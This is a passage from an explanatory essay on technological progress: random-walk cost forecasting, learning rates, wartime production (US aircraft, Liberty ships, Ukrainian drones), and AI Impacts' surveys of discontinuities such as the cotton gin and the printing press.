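Both laws describe smooth curves, but real costs jump about. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore turned Moore's law into a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The logarithms are natural. The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a product that is getting cheaper. The shock is a random number with an average of zero, and its standard deviation is the volatility.

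This model treats shocks as permanent, so it allows for a single step in cost. Suppose that a product costs $100, its cost normally falls by 6 per cent a year, and a new process cuts it to $50 the next year. A forecaster who kept to the old trend line would expect a cost of about $88 a year after that, as if the saving would disappear. A random walk forecast starts from the new level and comes to $47.

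Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, using only six years of data for each forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. In the simplest version of the model, errors should grow as follows:

(typical error)² = volatility² × (h + h²/n)

Here h is the horizon in years and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The h term comes from new shocks, which pile up over time. The h²/n term comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that the forecaster repeats every year. For PVC, whose volatility is 0.057, the formula gives these typical errors, expressed as the factor by which the true cost differs from the forecast:

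| Years ahead | With 5 past yearly changes | With 20 past yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.77 | 1.43 |

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond could account for this by letting each shock carry over partly into the following year. This correction raises the ten-year error in the right-hand column from 1.25 to about 1.36. At the longest horizons, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, although few products had records long enough to test this.

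Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty remains even with a strong trend. Panel prices had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Using 33 yearly price changes, they still estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The three studies are not independent, because J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all of them and most of the data come from one database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Their agreement shows that the results hold under different statistical methods, but it provides little evidence that they would hold for a different set of products.

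### How large a fall would be unusual

A product's drift and volatility show how large a one-year fall in cost has to be to count as unusual. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the change in log cost will be more than two standard deviations below the drift in about one year out of 44. For PVC, with a drift of −0.064 and a volatility of 0.057, that limit is −0.064 − 2 × 0.057 = −0.178. Since e^(−0.178) is 0.837, a fall of more than 16 per cent in one year would be unusual.

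The same calculation for four products, with Lafond and colleagues' estimates, gives very different limits:

| Product | Drift | Volatility | Fall in a typical year | Unusual one-year fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | −0.022 | 0.080 | 2% | More than 17% |
| PVC | −0.064 | 0.057 | 6% | More than 16% |
| Solar panels | −0.121 | 0.153 | 11% | More than 35% |
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.240 | 39% | More than 62% |

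(The data also include a series labelled "automotive", with a drift of −0.076 and a volatility of 0.047. It measures performance instead of cost, so the equivalent limit of 16 per cent does not apply to the cost of making a car.)

If the cost of PVC halved in a year, the change would be 11 standard deviations beyond the drift, too large to attribute to ordinary variation. For transistors, a halving would be only slightly better than an average year. Farmer and Lafond found that products with faster progress generally had more erratic progress too, though they knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

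An unusual fall in this sense can still be a small discontinuity. At its normal pace, PVC takes 2.8 years to become 16 per cent cheaper, so a fall of that size in one year puts it only 1.8 years ahead of trend. Even halving in price in one year would put it 9.8 years ahead, just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. The limits are also approximate, because Lafond and colleagues had only 22 years of data for PVC, too few to contain many events expected once in 44 years.

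### Why learning rates differ

Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply learning rates of about 5 per cent for Danish wind turbines, 13 per cent for primary aluminium, 25 per cent for PVC and 45 per cent for transistors. They suspect that the traditional figure of 20 per cent reflects which products early researchers happened to study.

Some of the range comes from how researchers calculate learning rates. The estimate for isopropyl alcohol is 69 per cent, but the data cover only nine years, and at its growth rate of about 2.3 per cent a year, cumulative production would have needed 30 years to double. Costs fell by about 4 per cent a year, perhaps for reasons unrelated to experience, and the formula extrapolated that decline to a full doubling.

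McNerney and colleagues suggest that the real differences arise because some designs are harder to improve piece by piece. Their model starts with a single component whose cost is between 0 and 1. Engineers try alternatives with costs drawn at random from that range and keep any that are cheaper. At a cost of 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, while at 0.1 only one in ten does. A success halves the cost on average, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the last. This produces the same kind of curve as Wright's law if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production.

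In most products, changing one component means changing others. A smaller engine, for instance, may need a different gearbox. In the model, a change to one component gives new costs to a whole group, and the engineers accept it only if the group becomes cheaper in total. Good results for several components at once are rare, so progress slows down. In the long run:

a = 1 ÷ (γ × d)

Here d is the number of components each change affects, including the one the engineers set out to improve, and γ measures how hard a single component is to improve. When γ is 1, the learning rate is 50 per cent if d is 1, 21 per cent if d is 3 and 11 per cent if d is 6. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate.

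Components in real designs also differ in how many others they affect. The component that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. The product's total cost then hardly changes for long periods, until a rare improvement to that component causes a sudden large fall. If several components are equally hard to improve, their successes average out and progress looks steady, as it did in the price of the Model T. However, this explanation relies on a model of simplified designs improved by random search, and real engineers do not search at random.

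Raw materials can also limit progress. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traces the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The earliest plants turned less than 3 per cent of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years and then stayed at 32 to 34 per cent. Construction costs fell until 1970 and then rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at roughly 40 per cent of the total cost, so even if everything else were free, the cost of coal power would fall by at most about 60 per cent.

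Estimates also depend on whose experience the researcher counts. A solar installer in one country may learn mainly from its own projects or from what others do abroad. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares these possibilities for all solar installation costs except the panels. It finds that most of the learning is global, even though much of the work is local. A forecaster who counted only one country's installations could get the future cost badly wrong.

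New technologies have no record from which to estimate a learning rate, so forecasters often have to borrow one from products that seem similar. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) warns that this is very uncertain. It also notes that nuclear reactors have sometimes had negative learning, with costs rising as companies built more of them. Analysts still need some figure for planning. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, uses Wright's law in its cost estimates for fusion power and treats the learning rate as one of the uncertain quantities.

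### Does experience cause the fall?

Making more of a product to make it cheaper, as Wright's law is often read to advise, works only if production lowers costs. Lower costs may instead lead to more production, because lower prices increase sales.

Suppose a product became 10 per cent cheaper every year entirely because of discoveries in university laboratories. If each 1 per cent cut in price raised sales by about 2 per cent, sales would grow by 23 per cent a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production would then give a perfect Wright curve with a learning rate of 29 per cent, even though the manufacturers had learned nothing. A government that subsidised the product to move down the curve would increase production but would not make its cost fall any faster.

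Lafond and colleagues raise this objection but set it aside to keep their model simple. They say the link between cost and cumulative production is well established but not proven to be causal. Hindcasting cannot settle the question, since a rule can forecast well without identifying a cause. Better evidence would come from cases in which production rose for reasons unrelated to price, such as wartime orders for aircraft and ships.

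Other research they cite suggests a mixture of causes. Funk and Magee found large improvements in technologies that manufacturers had hardly begun to produce, which learning on the factory floor cannot explain. Sinclair and co-authors argued that a firm with growing sales expects to sell more in future and so has more reason to pay for research. In that case, production does lower costs, by encouraging research.

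*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright's original evidence came only from the manufacture of fixed designs. But modern curves for transistors or solar panels span many generations of design, and most of the improvement may come from the new designs.

### Products and steps that the data miss

The database contains products that people chose to study, often because their costs were falling. Many of the chemicals come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, a firm that promoted experience curves to its clients. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. This suited their purpose of studying products that improve, but a forecaster looking at a young technology does not know whether its costs will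 fall as those of solar panels did or show no clear improvement, as with nuclear electricity.

Failed products are even harder to find. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data, so a product that manufacturers abandoned after three years could not qualify. Lafond and colleagues included only products whose output was growing. The measured errors therefore describe forecasts for technologies that were already successful, and forecasts for untested ones would probably be worse.

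Yearly data also make sudden changes look more gradual. Suppose a new machine cuts a product's cost from $100 to $50 on 1 July. The average cost is $100 in the year before, $75 in the year of the change and $50 in the year after. The records therefore show falls of 25 and 33 per cent instead of a single fall of 50 per cent. Averaging across an industry spreads the change over an even longer period, as in the long price series for light. Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging can even create the carry-over between years that they found in the shocks.

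Changes in the long-term pace cause a different problem. Farmer and Lafond included the errors from several clear breaks in trend in their data, and found that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But most of their records cover less than 30 years, so a change as large as the one Nordhaus found in computing around the Second World War could easily fall outside them. Nagy and colleagues accept that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short periods.

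## Wartime production

Cost curves don't establish whether making more of a product lowers its cost. War is the closest thing to an experiment, because militaries order aircraft and ships based on events at the front, with little regard to price, and their orders can multiply within months. Between 1940 and 1944, American factories increased their munitions output about 28-fold. Much of that growth came from more workers and buildings, and economists disagree about whether American manufacturing as a whole became more or less productive.

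### American output from 1940 to 1944

In May 1940, days after Germany invaded France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country did not have the capacity to build them. In 1944 alone it built almost twice that number. The table gives rounded official figures for military aircraft and merchant ships, and estimates of all combat munitions, including aircraft, from Raymond Goldsmith's *The Power of Victory* (1946):

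| Year | Military aircraft | Merchant ships (million tons of carrying capacity) | Combat munitions (billion dollars at 1944 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | under 1 | 1.5 |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 8 | 20 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 19 | 38 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 16 | 42 |

On average, the number of aircraft built doubled every year, and munitions output grew by about 130 per cent a year. Growth was fastest early on, when output was still low. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) reports that the United States built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and the end of the war, only one in twelve of them before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By 1944, aircraft and munitions output were each growing by little more than 10 per cent a year.

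Part of the increase came from converted factories. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942, and Ford began making armoured cars and bombers. By 1944 munitions made up roughly 40 per cent of manufacturing output. A converted car factory makes tanks instead of cars, so weapons output can rise much faster than total output.

The government also paid for new plants. Field calculates that government-owned manufacturing capital equalled about 8 per cent of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 per cent in 1944.

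Longer hours helped mainly at the start. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) uses the monthly reports that aircraft makers had to send to the Army Air Forces. In 1942 the average production worker in a typical plant worked nearly 50 hours a week. Plants also ran more shifts, and by the end of that year the median plant ran for the equivalent of 87 fully staffed hours a week, compared with about 60 in peacetime. Hours per worker and hours per plant both fell during 1943, while output was surging, so longer hours cannot explain the later growth.

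According to the same reports, hours worked and factory floor space each grew by a factor of about 2.5 after January 1942, while the number of aircraft produced grew by a factor of 3.5. The same labour and space therefore produced roughly 40 per cent more aircraft (3.5 / 2.5 = 1.4). On a logarithmic scale, nearly three quarters of the growth came from additional inputs and the rest from productivity. If output is measured by total aircraft weight instead, Ilzetzki puts the productivity gain at roughly 250 per cent, because the average aircraft became much heavier. Counting aircraft treats a trainer and a four-engined bomber as equal, but it isn't obvious that an aircraft's value rises in proportion to its weight either.

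### The Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo vessel that the US Maritime Commission began ordering in 1941. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them, the longest production run of any ship design up to that time. Workers welded large sections together in sheds and open areas inland, and cranes lifted the sections onto the ways, the berths where each hull took shape. A yard could build only as many ships at once as it had ways, so assembling sections elsewhere let it launch ships much more often.

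Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected the records of the four largest yards:

| Yard | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship | Fall in hours | Days to build, first ship | Days to build, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 73% | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 70% | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 61% | 244 | 40 |
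| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 50% | 253 | 25 |

The quickest ships came before the end of production. Calship's record was 406,000 labor hours, for a ship it delivered in June 1943, 16 months after its first. The Richmond yard once built a ship in seven days, but that was a publicity stunt, and its next fastest took 25 days.

The cost of a ship fell much less than the labour needed to build it. Calship's first Liberty cost $3.8 million and its last $2.7 million, a fall of 29 per cent. Over the 26 months between the two deliveries, labour hours per ship fell by about 45 per cent a year and cost by about 14 per cent a year. Cost fell at close to the same rate as the Model T's price did before the First World War.

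Economists came to treat the Liberty ships as their best evidence for learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers become more productive through practice. The yards seemed to have kept building the same ship with the same equipment, so practice was the obvious explanation. In 1965 Leonard Rapping estimated that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output was associated with an 11 to 34 per cent increase in what it could produce with the same labour and shipways.

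Thompson found that the equipment had changed. Rapping had measured a yard's capital by its number of shipways, which hardly changed. But the initial plans for Calship accounted for only about a third of its eventual investment. In January 1942, after workers had laid nineteen keels, the Maritime Commission approved $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and welding equipment. In June, after fifty keels, it approved another $1.9 million, partly for cranes that could lift larger sections. Capital and cumulative output rose together, so in a study without data on capital, the effects of capital would look like the effects of experience.

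The early ships are also a misleading baseline. Calship laid its first keel while much of the yard was still under construction, and Thompson estimates that low productivity on the first dozen or so ships may account for half of the later improvement.

The ships also varied in quality. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous, and Thompson blamed poor supervision and bonuses that rewarded fast welding. Ships were more likely to crack if they were built when their yard's productivity was higher. After accounting for capital, quality and several smaller changes at Calship, he concluded that learning could explain almost none of the increase in productivity.

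That conclusion is probably too strong. Managers may have learned from the first ships which cranes and sheds they needed, in which case some of the investment resulted from experience. Thompson replies that the major investments followed sudden increases in the government's orders. The January 1942 approval, for instance, came on the same day as a contract for 109 more ships. Learning is therefore unlikely to explain when the yards invested, but it may still have influenced what managers chose to buy. Thompson's later work makes a more modest claim, which Ilzetzki summarises as showing that capital explains a large part of the shipyards' gains.

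### Experience or the passage of time

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) collected wartime records for hundreds of products to separate the effect of experience, as in Wright's law, from the effect of time alone. A study of many products is less likely to be skewed by the peculiarities of one shipyard.

In peacetime, cumulative production usually grows too smoothly for anyone to tell the two apart, but wartime production was much more erratic. Ford began making an armoured car, the M-20, in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car continued to fall even as production dropped. With many such cases, the researchers could estimate both effects at once:

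monthly change in log cost = α + β × monthly change in log cumulative production

Here α is the change that comes with time alone, and β gives the learning rate once time is allowed for. The researchers had three sets of data, which produced the following results (converted to yearly falls and learning rates):

| Data | Average fall in cost per year | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to time |
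|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per item, 152 series, mostly aircraft | 55% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 9% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven army procurement categories | 9% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. Higher production lowered costs, but by less than an ordinary cost curve would suggest. When they left time out of a conventional analysis of the labour data, they found the traditional learning rate of 20 per cent. At the 4 per cent rate for unit costs, a tenfold increase in cumulative production lowers the cost by only about 12 per cent, compared with roughly half at a 20 per cent rate.

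The labour needed to make a typical item in the first row fell at a rate of 55 per cent a year, partly because many of the series cover the first months of production, when improvement is quickest. But the full cost of the much broader range of products in the second row fell by 9 per cent a year, which is fast by historical standards but slower than the fall in the price of the Model T in peacetime.

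The study's measure of experience may also reflect anything else that grew along with production. The researchers had no product-level data on machinery or research, so they could not rule out Thompson's explanation that the improvement came from new equipment. They also had to estimate manufacturers' prewar output, and under other plausible assumptions the share due to time rises to as much as 70 per cent. The contract-price result is the weakest of the three, since the effect of experience disappears if each category has its own time trend.

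### Aircraft plants under pressure

Another problem is that the government preferred to order from plants it expected to deliver. A plant that was already improving quickly would then receive more orders, and its long production record would look like the cause of its productivity. Ilzetzki found this pattern in the aircraft data, where production lines that later accumulated more output had already been more productive in earlier months.

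Ilzetzki dealt with this by using changes in military strategy. The army and navy might choose one bomber plant over another because it was efficient, but whether they needed bombers or transport planes depended on the war. In August 1943, for example, American forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers on a raid beyond the range of their fighters, which strengthened the case for building escorts. He therefore predicted the demand on each production line from the number of aircraft of the same broad type made on all other lines. He compared productivity across 61 plants and 83 models.

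A 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. Total factor productivity rose by a similar amount, even after allowing for machinery and extra shifts. If the same relationship holds for large increases, doubling the orders for a production line would make it about 26 per cent more productive.

Plants with little spare capacity gained more. Those already running more shifts than the median gained 60 per cent more in output per hour than other plants, and twice as much in total factor productivity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A manager whose plant already runs day and night can't meet a new order by switching on idle machines, and has to find a better way of working. Many companies switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, with advice from the car industry. Busy plants also sent more work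 to subcontractors and did better at limiting absenteeism.

Plants were not randomly assigned to be busy, and the busy ones were older on average, though the result remains after allowing for age. The comparison also excludes any change that affected all plants equally, so it shows which plants improved more but not how much the industry improved overall.

### Did manufacturing become less productive?

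Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that it then fell by 1.4 per cent a year until 1948, when it was about 9 per cent lower than in 1941. He estimates a steeper fall during the war, of 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945.

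His explanation is that the war forced factories to switch from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Shortages then interrupted production, and companies made the shortages worse by hoarding materials. The cost of making each new product fell with practice, but much of that experience was no longer useful after the next switch.

The cost of every product can fall while overall productivity also falls. Suppose a factory has cut the cost of a B-24 bomber to $200,000. It then switches to the larger B-29, which costs $1 million at first and $500,000 a few years later. The cost of each bomber has fallen. But if one B-29 does the work of two B-24s, the cost of one B-24's worth of bombing capacity has risen from $200,000 to $250,000. If it does the work of three, that cost has fallen to $167,000. In reality, the B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average, and there was no ordinary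 market to show what its longer range and heavier load were worth.

Official statistics do not reliably show how productivity changed during the war. Government statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat because they had no better data. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was estimated from hours worked and officials' assumptions about rising productivity. Field therefore relies most on comparing 1941 with 1948, two years when factories mainly produced civilian goods.

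Even that comparison depends on how he treats capital. The decline comes mainly from his estimate that manufacturing capital grew by 6.75 per cent a year, since output per hour was almost the same in both years. At the weight he gives to capital, that growth alone should have added about 2 per cent a year to output. Some of the equipment became obsolete early because it could only make weapons that nobody ordered after 1945. Leaving it out of the capital estimate would make the surviving factories look more productive, but would also ignore much of what the country had paid for.

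### How far the studies agree

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Lafond and colleagues follow the cost of the same product over time, and Ilzetzki compares production lines. Field's figures for the whole sector include the productivity lost in switching between products. A company could therefore become much better at making B-29s while manufacturing as a whole was still less productive than it had been when it made cars and refrigerators.

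The size of the gain also depends on the starting date. The 40 per cent gain in aircraft production is measured from January 1942, when many plants were new or expanding and their productivity was probably low. Field measures from 1941, before most of the disruption caused by the switch to war production. Part of the later gain may have been a recovery from that disruption, just as the second dozen Liberty ships compared well with the first.

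The studies do disagree on other points. Lafond and colleagues find that experience lowers costs and that the current rate of production hardly matters. In Ilzetzki's data, the effect of experience fades quickly once he controls for current production, though he warns that the two effects are almost impossible to separate. His objection about which plants received orders also applies to Lafond and colleagues' labour data, because 124 of their 152 series come from aircraft plants. It applies less to their product-level costs, because the government had fewer alternatives when it needed a particular kind of weapon. Those costs also show the smallest effect of experience.

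The studies leave little doubt that a huge increase in demand can make a specific product cheaper within a year or two. There is much less evidence that the war permanently raised the pace of improvement. Field points out that most of what factories learned applied only to particular weapons, most of which they stopped making in 1945. This is a reason for caution about forecasts that use the war as a precedent for mass-producing robots.

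### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine has rapidly expanded its production of military drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026), Cat Buchatskiy of Snake Island, a military research group, puts the starting figure at about 3,000 drones in February 2022. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) reports independent analysts' estimates that Ukraine built around 4 million in 2025 and will build 5 or 6 million in 2026.

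The 1,300-fold increase from 3,000 drones to 4 million means very little because, according to Buchatskiy, 99 per cent of the 3,000 came from China as finished products, so Ukraine's own production started from almost nothing. The large expansion began only in the summer of 2023, with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a camera. Production is expected to grow by 25 to 50 per cent in 2026, a slowdown similar to the one in American aircraft production once output was already high.

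Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025, an increase of about 270 per cent, not 370. This figure covers one buyer's purchases, which can grow much faster than national production. Officials also say that Ukraine could make 20 million drones a year if its allies paid for them, but this is a claim about potential output from a government seeking the money. None of these figures includes working hours or unit costs, so they show how fast output grew but cannot establish how productivity changed.

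Ukraine now assembles almost all of its drones itself, but it was able to expand production so quickly partly because Chinese factories were already mass-producing the parts. China's share of direct deliveries of parts fell from nearly 90 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, according to UA.News' *China’s share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%* (2026). Ukraine's dependence on China is probably higher than this, because some parts listed in customs records as Polish or Czech may come from China. Ukrainian factories also need imported magnets to make their own motors and imported cells to assemble batteries.

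A manager at the drone maker TAF Industries estimates that replacing all Chinese parts with Western ones could raise costs by up to 60 per cent. At that upper limit, a fixed budget would buy about 38 per cent fewer drones. Some parts are not available in sufficient numbers at any price. European factories make about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. More assembly workshops would not close that gap.

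## Surveys that count sudden advances

To estimate how often sudden advances happen, researchers have to start from a list of technologies and apply the same test to each, rather than rely on famous cases such as Terry's clocks and Ford's cars. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of where its earlier trend would have taken it. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, sorted 50 technologies by his own judgement and estimated that 8 to 24 per cent of them had a big discontinuity. Hardly any of the jumps in either survey were in the cost of making something.

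### How AI Impacts found its cases

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group searched for sudden advances. The group collected around ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty on its website. It also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes and noted what the graphs were about.

They then looked for things to measure. If someone told them that fishing hooks had suddenly become much stronger, they might look for records of the hooks' strength, their cost or the number of fish one hook could catch. They preferred measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. They never investigated, or never finished investigating, about fifty of the suggestions.

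For each new data point, the researchers inferred a trend from the earlier points. They assumed either a straight line or constant percentage growth unless the data clearly fitted something else. They calculated the rate from the first and last points of the period they thought relevant. After two jumps in a row, they treated the faster pace as the new trend. One researcher then judged which jumps clearly departed from an established trend.

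AI Impacts reports these totals:

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | Clear, at least 10 years | Clear, at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, counts three times under slightly different definitions of the tallest structure.

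Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last column: the *Great Eastern*, the first nuclear weapons, the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the first intercontinental missile, a high-temperature superconductor and the Paris Gun, a German cannon that fired shells 25 miles into the air. None of the ten was an advance in the cost or speed of manufacturing.

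Some of these jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

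### Why the frequencies are a loose upper bound

AI Impacts looked for trends that people already suspected of jumping, so its sample almost certainly contains too many jumps. If 5 out of 100 trends contain a jump, and people nominate four of those five along with six ordinary trends, the sample's rate will be 40 per cent instead of 5. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as an upper bound for similar technologies. The bound is rough because the researchers covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps in the rest.

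Even so, Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought. She had believed that few existed because good examples were hard to find, but the group later found many in places where it had not particularly expected them.

The yearly rate is harder to interpret. On average, each trend had about one clear jump of a century or more of progress per thousand years. When the group pooled the years of every trend, it found only about two discontinuities of any size per ten thousand years, because those years include long periods of ancient history with almost no data. The altitude record, for example, starts about 350,000 years ago.

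The survey also offers some evidence on whether jumps are one-time steps or the start of faster progress. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this pattern is real, a jump makes further fast progress more likely. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

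### The cotton gin

The amount of cotton one person could clean in a day is the closest measure in the survey to labour productivity in a factory. Before Whitney, gins pinched the fibre off the seeds with rollers. The common foot gin left workers with both hands free to feed in cotton. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 fed itself and ran on animal, wind or water power. Whitney replaced the rollers with wire teeth that pulled the fibre through a metal grate.

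AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* relies mostly on second- or third-hand claims, which the researchers sorted into credible and not credible. Among the credible claims, the record rises from 32.5 pounds per person per day in 1747 to 125 in 1788 and 333 in 1795. Between the first two dates, output grew by about 3.3 per cent a year. At that pace, the rise from 125 to 333 pounds would have taken 30 years instead of seven, so the discontinuity is 23 years.

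The 333 pounds came from an improved copy of Whitney's machine. His 1793 original was 25 years ahead of trend if it worked equally well, and 13 years ahead if it made only half the gain. The group therefore gives a range of 10 to 25 years.

A different trend line changes the result completely:

| Assumed trend before the 1795 gin | Discontinuity |
|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth since 1747 (AI Impacts' choice) | 23 years |
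| Straight line since 1747 | 85 years |
| Constant percentage growth since 4000 BC, starting from 1 pound a day | About 1,170 years |

AI Impacts' choice seems the most sensible, because anyone watching the industry in 1790 would have known that gins were improving much faster than in ancient times. But it relies on just two earlier data points, the gins of 1747 and 1788. Each of these also looks like a jump of over a thousand years. The researchers suspect this reflects missing records, and they left both gins out of the total of 88.

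Claims about the gin also vary widely. Whitney said his machine cleaned 1,250 pounds per person per day, although later estimates for improved versions are below 400. *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, gives more than 50 pounds a day and contrasts this with the hours it took to clean a single pound by hand. But many planters already had foot gins, which Whitney estimated cleaned 25 pounds per worker a day, and 50 pounds is only twice that.

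AI Impacts doubts that Whitney's gin caused a large, sudden drop in the cost of cleaning a given value of cotton, but had no direct data on costs. The gin damaged the fibre, which lowered its value. However, it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but hard to clean. It was also safer than some rivals and, unlike the foot gin, did not need a skilled operator. Local mechanics rushed to copy it, and most plantations had one within about five years. Yet some planters kept using foot gins until the 1860s, which suggests that the new machine was not far cheaper for every purpose.

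Many popular accounts infer the gin's importance from the growth of the cotton industry. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* reports that American production rose from two million pounds to more than sixty million in about a decade, by 1805, or roughly 40 per cent a year. But Grace found that production was already growing at a similar pace before the gin. The evidence for those earlier years is limited because production figures begin only in 1790, so the group used exports for the 1780s. Exports were unusually low in 1790, and any comparison that starts there will exaggerate the growth that followed.

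Angela Lakwete, whose book *Inventing the Cotton Gin* supplied many of the figures, argues that the history of ginning was continuous and that roller gins kept competing with Whitney's design for decades. But very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself, according to the conference poster *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, so they may not be able to settle the matter soon.

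### The printing press

The summary of AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* dates the printing press to 1492. This must be a mistake, because the main text says that Johannes Gutenberg invented it around 1439 and mentions a printer in Florence who was producing copies of Plato in 1483.

The researchers wanted to measure pages per hour of work but found no data from before the printing press, so they instead used the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden's estimates of how many books Western Europe produced in each century. For manuscripts, the historians started from a sample of surviving copies and made many corrections for gaps. For printed books, they multiplied the number of titles in library catalogues by a cautious guess at the average print run.

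On these estimates, production rose from 2.75 million books in the fourteenth century to 17.6 million in the fifteenth. AI Impacts scores this as a discontinuity of 180 years. But the same series has discontinuities of about 160 years in 900 and about 135 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg. Because the series has only one data point per century, a century's lead over the trend is a lead of one point, and the rise could have taken anywhere from three years to eighty.

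The change of pace is clearer. The doubling time fell from 104 years to 43, though both printing technology and demand contributed. Buringh and van Zanden found that universities, monasteries and the growth of towns together explain almost 60 per cent of the variation in medieval book production. After printing arrived, cheap books encouraged more people to learn to read, and those readers bought more books.

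Prices would be a better guide to productivity, but the English records contain only 32 book prices from before 1450, for manuscripts of varying size and quality. Prices fell sharply after printing began, but they had fallen by a similar amount about a century earlier, perhaps when paper replaced parchment. Printing brought a clear jump if the trend is measured from after the switch to paper, but it may only have continued a long decline if the trend is measured from before the switch. AI Impacts considers the data too poor to decide which.

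The estimates for the size of the fall differ because they measure different things:

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for copying Plato, printer instead of scribe | 341-fold fall per copy | 1483 |
| Price of Dutch books | About 5-fold fall | 1460s and 1470s to 1485 |
| English wages relative to book prices | 20-fold rise | First 200 years of printing |

The first figure comes from a printer who charged three florins for a job that yielded 1,025 copies, when a scribe might have charged one florin for a single copy. For a print run of three, the printer would have been no cheaper than the scribe. The price of a book also had to cover paper, binding and unsold copies, so the price readers paid fell by much less than a factor of 341.

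If the fivefold fall in Dutch prices took about 15 years, prices dropped by 10 per cent a year. That is similar to the fastest cases from later manufacturing, slightly faster than the fall for Jerome's brass clocks and slower than for the Model T. The series has no Dutch prices from before printing, so nobody can say how far ahead of trend the fall was. The English figure is only 1.5 per cent a year, though most of that gain may have come early.

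### Jumps in features and jumps in cost

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measure. "Feature" trends measure a desirable quality other than the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. "Performance" trends measure something close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean.

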